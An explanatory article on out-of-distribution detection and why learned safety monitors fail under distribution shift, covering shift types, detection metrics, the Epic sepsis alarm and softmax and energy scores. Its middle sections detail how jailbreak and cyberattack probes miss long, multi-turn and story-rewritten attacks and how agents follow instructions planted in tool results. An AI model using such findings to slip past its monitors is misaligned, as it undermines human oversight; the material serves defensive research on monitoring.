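# Out-of-distribution detection and the assumption that training data represents deployment inputs

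## What does it mean for deployment inputs to differ from training data?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system in use receives inputs from a different distribution than its training data. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input or, for labelled data, to every possible pair of an input and its correct answer. Developers collect data, fit a model to one part of it, measure the model's errors on another part, and then release the model into a setting where they no longer choose the inputs. Those inputs can differ from the training data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or when users of a chatbot write in a language that its developers hardly sampled. Research on the subject developed in statistics and image recognition. It matters for AI safety because the components that monitor a model for dangerous behaviour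 usually learn from data too, so the same changes can make them fail.

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the classifier is given a photograph of an aeroplane, it still divides the probability between cat and dog, because it has no third class. If the photograph happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label the aeroplane a dog with high confidence, as Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). The output then looks the same as it would for a real dog.

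### The identical-distribution assumption

Standard practice assumes that training, validation and deployment inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are all independent draws from one distribution. If P is the distribution of inputs X and their correct answers Y in training, and Q is their distribution in deployment, the assumption requires that P(X, Y) = Q(X, Y). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call data in-distribution (ID) when this equality holds and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it fails.

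The assumption lets developers forecast how a model will perform in use. They cannot compute the true risk, the model's average loss over the whole distribution, because nobody has the whole distribution. They can compute the empirical risk, the average loss over a finite sample. If that sample played no part in training and P equals Q, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample grows. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier mislabels 5% of 10,000 held-out photographs. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), about 0.2 percentage points, so the error rate in use will very probably lie between 4.6% and 5.4%.

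If one photograph in five shows something other than a cat or a dog, every answer on those photographs is wrong, and the overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. A bigger validation set would not have revealed this, because it would have come from the same source as the training data and only made the 5% estimate more precise.

Classifiers also rely on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Training a model only on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. This assumption is hard to give up because the list of unknown classes is endless.

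### How the distribution can move

No model can handle inputs that are completely unlike its training data, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that any method has to assume something about the kind of shift between training data and deployment inputs. Four kinds recur in the literature.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
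| Covariate | The inputs, P(X) | The right answer for a given input | Training photographs of dogs, then drawings of dogs |
| Label | How common each class is, P(Y) | What each class looks like | An epidemic makes a disease common; its symptoms stay as they were |
| Concept | The right answer for a given input | Possibly the inputs themselves | "Coke" means one brand in some regions and any soft drink in others |
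| Semantic | The set of classes | The look of the known classes | A cat-and-dog classifier meets a fox |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a standard remedy for covariate shift, which is to weight each training example by Q(X)/P(X), the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. If night-time photographs make up 10% of the training data and 50% of deployment inputs, each night-time photograph gets a weight of 5 and each daytime one a weight of about 0.56. The resulting estimate is very noisy unless the two distributions are close, and if the training data contains no night-time photographs, weighting cannot make up for their absence. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input has not changed. Developers rarely have labels for deployment inputs, so they cannot test this assumption, and the paper objects to it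 on safety grounds for that reason.

Label shift can mislead a model even though each disease still produces the same symptoms at the same rates. Suppose a cough occurs in 80% of people with some disease and 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with a cough has about a 7% chance of having it. If 20% have it, the chance is about 67%. A model trained when 1% of patients had the disease will miss most cases when 20% do.

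The terminology is not settled. Tamang and colleagues treat concept and semantic shift as one type, while Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "semantic (label) shift". The distinction matters for detection. Semantic shift can change how inputs look, since a fox looks somewhat different from a dog, but under a pure concept shift inputs look the same as before, so a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect the change.

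An input can also differ from the training data in both category and appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, with examples from driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system trained without bicycles, whereas nightfall is a covariate shift because the categories stay the same but the system performs worse on them. A bicycle at night combines both shifts if the training data contained only daytime scenes without bicycles.

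OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD and an aeroplane is far OOD. Researchers usually build such cases from public image collections. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100 as near OOD and MNIST as far OOD. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred other classes, while MNIST contains handwritten digits. Near OOD inputs are harder to detect. Valdenegro-Toro measures nearness in feature space, the space of internal vectors from which a classifier computes its logits. People may judge similarity differently, since the aeroplane that the classifier mistakes for a dog doesn't look like a dog.

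### Why the boundary depends on the task

Developers cannot observe the training distribution directly. They have only a finite sample, which many different distributions could have produced. Whether an input is ID or OOD can therefore depend on how the data was collected. Suppose a collection of pet photographs contains no hairless cats. If the photographs came from randomly chosen pet owners, a hairless cat that appears in deployment is a rare ID input, because the sample could have included one. If the photographer visited only shows for long-haired breeds, the same picture is OOD.

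Li and colleagues use this point to separate OOD detection from the older field of outlier detection, because an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution without any shift. The distinction is looser in practice. Valdenegro-Toro counts missing breeds as OOD without asking how the gap arose. He also trained a network on MNIST digits and found that the inputs it was least certain about included malformed digits, all of which were ID.

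The line between ID and OOD is no clearer when inputs change gradually. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the unaltered photographs to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. These results don't show at which step the photographs become OOD. A fresh draw from the training distribution P is ID by definition, so the paper goes too far in arguing that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously ID. It cites a finding that ordinary test images almost never fall inside the region that the training images enclose. That finding does rule out using the edge of the region as the boundary, which would be the simplest way to draw it.

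People decide which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD) according to what the model is for. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes the broader point that tasks are never inherent in data and that humans always define them. Yang and colleagues hold that in most classification, "distribution" should refer to the labels. On that reading, a classifier with a label for dogs but none for foxes should handle a drawing of a dog and reject a fox. For medical images, they want a far more conservative model that rejects anything deviating from its training data, which would include a familiar organ imaged by an unfamiliar scanner. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that if researchers use the term loosely, they may mistake progress on one kind of OOD data for progress on all of them.

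Being OOD is also different from being misclassified. Guérin and colleagues' network still classified four in five photographs correctly at the first step of added brightness, and it misclassified 6.3% of unaltered ID photographs. A perfect OOD detector would flag none of those ID errors. Guérin and colleagues therefore prefer "out-of-model-scope" detection, which flags the inputs that the particular model gets wrong.

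### Monitors and how to measure them

A monitor is a component that reads a deployed model's inputs, internal states or outputs and raises an alarm. An OOD detector is a monitor that scores how unlike the training data an input is, which says nothing about whether the input is harmful. It computes a score s(x) for each input x and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. (Some methods score in the opposite direction, with low values for unfamiliar inputs.)

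Suppose ten photographs reach the cat-and-dog classifier, six of them ID and four OOD, and a detector scores them as follows.

| Photograph | Kind | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabby cat | ID | 0.05 |
| Spaniel | ID | 0.10 |
| Black cat | ID | 0.20 |
| Poodle | ID | 0.25 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.30 |
| Cat under a blanket | ID | 0.40 |
| Horse | OOD | 0.60 |
| Hairless cat | ID, rare | 0.70 |
| Chair | OOD | 0.80 |
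| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags the last four rows. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Here the FPR is one in six, or 17%, because the detector flags the hairless cat. Recall is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag. Here recall is three in four, or 75%, because the detector misses the fox.

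Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR at every threshold, does not. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The four OOD and six ID photographs here form 24 pairs. The fox scores higher than four of the ID photographs, the horse higher than five, and the chair and the aeroplane each higher than all six. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

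FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only six ID photographs, the detector has to accept all six to reach 95%, so the threshold rises to 0.70 and the fox and the horse both pass, giving an FPR@95 of 50%. Yang and colleagues follow the convention that counts ID inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" in FPR@95 is an OOD input that the detector accepted, whereas plain FPR, as defined above, counts false alarms.

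A single hairless cat accounts for much of the gap between a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR@95, and papers that report only one of the two can give very different impressions of the same detector. Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 were OOD, this detector at its threshold of 0.50 would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 1,700 false alarms, but its AUROC would still be 0.875. For such imbalanced cases, the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) suggests the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

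The four OOD photographs in this example appeared by chance, unlike adversarial inputs, which someone chooses in order to make a model or its monitor fail.

### Where the problem comes from

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for balancing errors against rejections. If referring a case to a person is t times as bad as a mistake, the system should refer it whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − t. With t at 0.1, it refers every case where that probability is below 90%. Chow assumed that the classes and their probabilities are known, so the rule works for a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog, but not for a photograph of an aeroplane, which belongs to neither class. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning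 with a Reject Option*, call rejection in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection.

Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) addresses the difficulty, in industrial applications, of showing that a trained network will keep producing reliable outputs in routine use. It identifies novel inputs as an important source of error. Bishop proposed a numerical measure of novelty and tested it on oil pipeline monitoring.

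*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* established distribution shift as a problem for AI safety. Its running example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors and deployed in an office, where its harsh cleaning materials do damage and it may try to wash a pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system under shift to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect when it is performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail to detect their own errors, transcribing noisy speech wrongly and with high confidence. Within months of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a simple detector. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017.

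"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) also warns that learned safety checks "may fail silently and unpredictably" when real-world data differ enough from the training data. For example, a robot might rely on its own vision system to judge whether a route is clear.

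## Why do monitors fail when the inputs shift?

A trained monitor can fail in deployment for four reasons. Safe inputs may score higher than they did in validation, so the threshold produces far more false alarms than planned. Harmful inputs of a new kind may score too low to raise an alarm. The monitor may rely on features that accompanied harm only in its training data. Finally, developers may update the monitored model, which changes the internal states that the monitor reads even if users send the same inputs. Several of these often happen at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, a new threshold can bring false alarms back down, but it cannot fix a monitor that relies on the wrong features.

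### A threshold stops giving its intended false positive rate

Suppose a monitor scores conversations for harmfulness. On safe conversations in the validation data, its scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developers want a false positive rate of 1%, so they set the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of these scores exceed. After release, real users write less tidily and raise touchier subjects, even in safe conversations. The scores for safe conversations are still normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but their mean rises to 1. The threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the false positive rate is 9.2%. With 100,000 safe conversations a day, false alarms rise from 1,000 to 9,200.

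The stricter the threshold, the larger the proportional increase in false alarms. The same shift raises an FPR of 5% to 26%, about five times as many false alarms, and an FPR of 0.1% to 1.8%, eighteen times as many. This is a problem for large services, which need very low FPRs because nearly all of their traffic is safe. The operators can bring the FPR back to 1% by raising the threshold to 3.33, but if harmful conversations score N(3, 1), recall falls from 75% to 37%.

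*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) measured this effect on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Most of these detectors read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then counted false alarms on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, had an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it monitored. The highest figure is about what a shift of one standard deviation would produce in the example above. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could push the FPR to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. On a second collection of real users' prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations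 of detector and model.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but recall fell. For one detector, a linear probe (a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it monitors), average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak dropped from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the earlier recall had therefore depended on thresholds that also produced more false alarms.

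*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar gap for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Just after an agent received a tool result containing planted instructions, the probes used its activations to predict whether it would follow those instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% in testing.

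Each of Gao's cases covered ten attempts at one task, and one alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Counting by task instead of by attempt raises the false alarm rate. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. A developer who validates a monitor on single messages but deploys it on whole tasks will get more alarms than planned, even if the inputs don't shift.

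According to Gao, a developer needs at least 59 independent safe validation cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. By the same formula, a rate of 1% requires 299 cases. This guarantee covers only deployment cases from the same distribution as the validation cases.

### New kinds of harmful input score low

Operators can notice a shift in safe traffic because the number of alarms jumps, and they can also test the stream of scores for a shift directly. A shift in harmful inputs may leave no sign, since a missed input raises no alarm.

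In the original example, safe inputs score N(0, 1) and the threshold is 2.33. The monitor catches 75% of the harmful inputs it was built for, which score N(3, 1). Now a new kind of harmful input appears that scores N(1.5, 1). The monitor still tends to score it above safe inputs, with an AUROC of 0.86, but catches only 20% of it. If the new kind makes up a tenth of all harmful inputs, overall recall falls from 75% to 69%, which anyone looking only at the average will hardly notice. Guard models, language models trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, can also miss kinds of failure absent from their training data.

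A high AUROC does little to prevent this. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. The sample is small, and Gao had decided in advance that a firm conclusion would need at least 40 such cases.

### Long attacks and the probes for Gemini

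*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial language models. Probes add little to the cost of the service because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model that read every conversation might double it. The shift to longer inputs caused the most trouble. Most attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Gemini accepts about a million, enough for several code repositories.

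The researchers kept some kinds of input out of training and validation altogether, to see how the probes would cope with them.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary requests | No | No | Yes |
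| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks added | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

Even the short ordinary requests differed between the splits. The training requests came from one Google product, and the validation and test requests came from another. The validation set excluded coding requests, while the test set contained only coding requests. To make the long attacks, the researchers placed short harmful requests before, after or in between code repositories, so the harmful part was as explicit as in a short attack.

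A standard design, the attention probe, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. It flagged none of the long ordinary requests, which contradicts a statement in the paper that this design was "overtriggering" on long inputs.

Probes can miss harmful requests in long prompts because of how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The simplest probe averages them. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. On its own, the request averages 4 and is flagged. When the same request is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the prompt isn't flagged. The averaging probe in the study missed 99% of long attacks.

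An attention probe instead computes a weighted average, and it learns to weight some tokens more heavily. The weights must add up to one, so enough ordinary text will outweigh any fixed advantage the harmful tokens have. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. Among 5,000 ordinary tokens, the harmful request receives 97% of the total weight, and the prompt scores 3.8. Among 900,000, the request receives only 14%, and the score falls to −0.3.

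Kramár and colleagues tried designs that score a prompt by its most suspicious part. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each. Extra text can't lower a maximum, but it can raise it, because every additional token is another chance for a harmless passage to score high. One MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long ordinary requests, and a version with twenty heads flagged 82% of those requests. The researchers selected a compromise for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest, so a single odd token counts for less.

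| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary requests flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe (sliding windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
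| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The old attention probe handled long prompts as well as the new design did once it was trained on examples of them. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. The sliding-window probe came close to the same overall error when trained only on short inputs. So did a design from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve arrived at something like MultiMax on its own.

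The new designs succeeded because the researchers knew which shift to expect. Taking a maximum assumes that a prompt is harmful if any small part of it is, which helps detect a harmful request buried in code. It helps less against attacks whose intent emerges only over several turns. The selected probe still missed 26% of these, even though it was trained on attacks of this kind.

The paper also combines a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe scores every input, and the cascade accepts those below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the rest to the language model. Passing on 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars, and a cascade could outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, passing on more inputs made the results worse. The language model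 can correct the probe's mistakes only on inputs that score between the thresholds. If the probe scores a whole kind of attack below the lower threshold, the cascade accepts those attacks without passing them to the language model.

Google used these findings when it added probes to the Gemini models that the public uses. The researchers describe robustness to distribution shift as an unsolved problem, both for probes and for language models used as monitors. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, and Gemini Flash missed 21%. The only probe that missed fewer than 1% of the known jailbreaks also flagged 44% of long ordinary requests.

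### Features that predicted harm only in the training data

Training rewards a monitor for using any feature that separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones. If the harmful examples come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, the monitor can separate them by a difference in style between the collections, without detecting harm at all.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful collection of prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but could fail badly on prompts from other collections. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B classified 99.4% of the held-out prompts correctly, but recognised only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful prompts in two new collections. It also correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless prompts in another new collection, so it was treating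 nearly all unfamiliar prompts as harmless. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original collections, mostly with over 95% accuracy, which suggests that the task did not require much understanding.

Wang and colleagues tested which features the probes used by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but classified 83% to 100% correctly after a second rewrite changed the phrasing and kept the content. The probes had evidently learned how harmful prompts in the training data were phrased. They had also learned certain words, and raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

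These probes had unusually narrow training data, so the results do not prove that a model's activations lack information about harm. Broader data helps somewhat. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of such questions in the test set. That is far better than Wang and colleagues' figures but still about ten times the probe's rate on short ordinary requests.

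A probe can also pass a test for trigger words and still fail on other inputs. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports five probes that rarely flagged harmless questions such as how to kill a process. Their AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, but it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. At the original thresholds, each probe blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33, because no threshold could separate the overlapping scores of the two groups. The paper leaves open why the probes did worse on the pairs.

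### Updates to the monitored model

A probe takes another model's activations as input, so an update to that model shifts the probe's inputs even if users' prompts stay the same. Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* with linear probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were trained on the original models to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model ought to refuse. After training, Duan froze them and measured their AUROC again on the same held-out prompts after twelve different updates.

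Some kinds of model update harmed the probes far more often than others. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. About 14% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70 after fine-tuning, and none did after quantisation. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes about refusal. Part of that difference may come from the choice of updates, since some trained the models specifically to remove personal information from text.

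The information that the probes needed was usually still there. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes failed because the information had moved. A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one fixed direction. Suppose harmful and safe activations lie three standard deviations apart in that direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If fine-tuning turns the direction that separates them by 60 degrees, the gap along the old direction halves and the AUROC falls to 0.86, though the two groups are as far apart as before. (This assumes that the activations spread equally in all directions.)

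A developer can partly undo such a movement without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which was Duan's lenient criterion for success. The typical recovery was much better, and probes for personal information returned to about their original AUROC of 0.855. Duan concludes that none of the repaired probes needed its scores recalibrated, but AUROC can't establish that because it doesn't depend on the threshold. An operator would still have to check the FPR after a repair.

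Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the fixed direction. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred reference examples. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same. Their probes degraded less after updates than standard probes did. A probe could also work on an entirely different model without new labels, though less well. On one set of harmful and harmless conversations, moving the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. On trivia questions that invite common misconceptions, where the probe had to predict the correct answer, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73.

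### The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals met these problems before developers of language models did. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The alarm calculated a risk score for every patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

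Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan's result was lower mainly because Epic had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes to identify the patients and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The alarm therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed, and one of its inputs was whether they had ordered antibiotics. Antibiotic orders predict sepsis very well in such data, but they are of little use to a doctor who hasn't yet suspected it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and also found an AUROC below Epic's range, at 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

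The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the hospital committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

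Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, in the weeks around their first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not check how many alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the additional alerts may have been justified. Even so, staff had many more alerts to deal with as the pandemic reached them, and a threshold chosen for ordinary patients no longer kept their workload at the level the hospitals had planned.

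Michigan later went back to the original alarm and used it until late 2024, when the hospital adopted a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems after each had adapted it to its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The right threshold still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version for live alerts, and more than 100 still used the original.

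## How can a trained model score how unfamiliar an input is?

Some of these failures would do less damage if the system detected that an input was unlike its training data. Most OOD detectors compute their score from an existing classifier. As it processes an image, the classifier produces features, then logits, then probabilities, and a detector can use any of them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods mainly by whether they change how the model is trained. Methods that leave a trained model unchanged are the easiest to add, and the simplest of them uses only the classifier's highest probability.

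### Softmax confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability. If a classifier computes the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for an input x, the probability of class i is

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

and the unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. A photograph that the classifier labels "dog" with 98% confidence scores 0.02, and one that it labels with 60% confidence scores 0.40. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs producing less decisive logits than familiar ones.

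The probabilities are misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Softmax applies an exponential function to the logits, so even a modest lead produces high confidence (95% for a lead of 3 with two classes). The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. This difference in ranking is enough for a detector if its developers set the threshold on ID data. A threshold chosen by intuition, such as 50% confidence, would have accepted most of the noise.

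### The energy score

Softmax discards part of what the logits contain. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the score can't register whether the logits are high or low overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

where T is a constant called the temperature, here set to 1. High energy marks an input as unfamiliar. Two inputs with three logits each show the difference.

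| Logits | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (9, 5, 4) | 0.976 | −9.02 |

For the first input, e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰ = 152.1, and the natural logarithm of 152.1 is 5.02. The second input's logits are the first's with 4 added to each, so the energy falls by 4 while the probability stays the same. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

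The two scores are closely related, since the logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. In the table, −5.02 + 5 and −9.02 + 9 both equal −0.02. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher highest logit, and these differences partly cancel when the two are added.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss, −log p of the correct class, depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 4 to every logit doesn't change it. Training therefore doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which the energy measures. Trained networks tend to give familiar inputs low energy, but a developer has to check that this holds for a particular network. Liu and colleagues also present energy as theoretically aligned with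 the probability density of the inputs, but that alignment doesn't follow from this kind of training alone.

The level can also vary between classes for reasons unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes receive systematically larger logits on ID data, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. If the "dog" logit averages 3 on ID data and the "cat" logit averages 1, a dog logit of 5 and a cat logit of 3 both become 2.

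An even simpler score is the highest logit itself, which is 5 for the first input in the table and 9 for the second. Researchers arrived at it partly through ODIN, a method that divides the logits by a large temperature before applying softmax. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that ODIN works because this step returns the softmax score to the scale of the logits. That is only half right. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show that at a high temperature the highest softmax probability is approximately

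1/K + (highest logit − average logit) / (KT)

They call the highest logit the "level" and its lead over the average the "sharpness". In the example, both inputs have a sharpness of 3, so no temperature can separate them.

### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common kind of classifier becomes more certain as inputs move away from everything in its training data. These classifiers are networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

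As long as the same units are on and the same ones off, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. The finitely many on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line, and eventually it stays in one region. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless that region's V has two identical rows, for almost any x one logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

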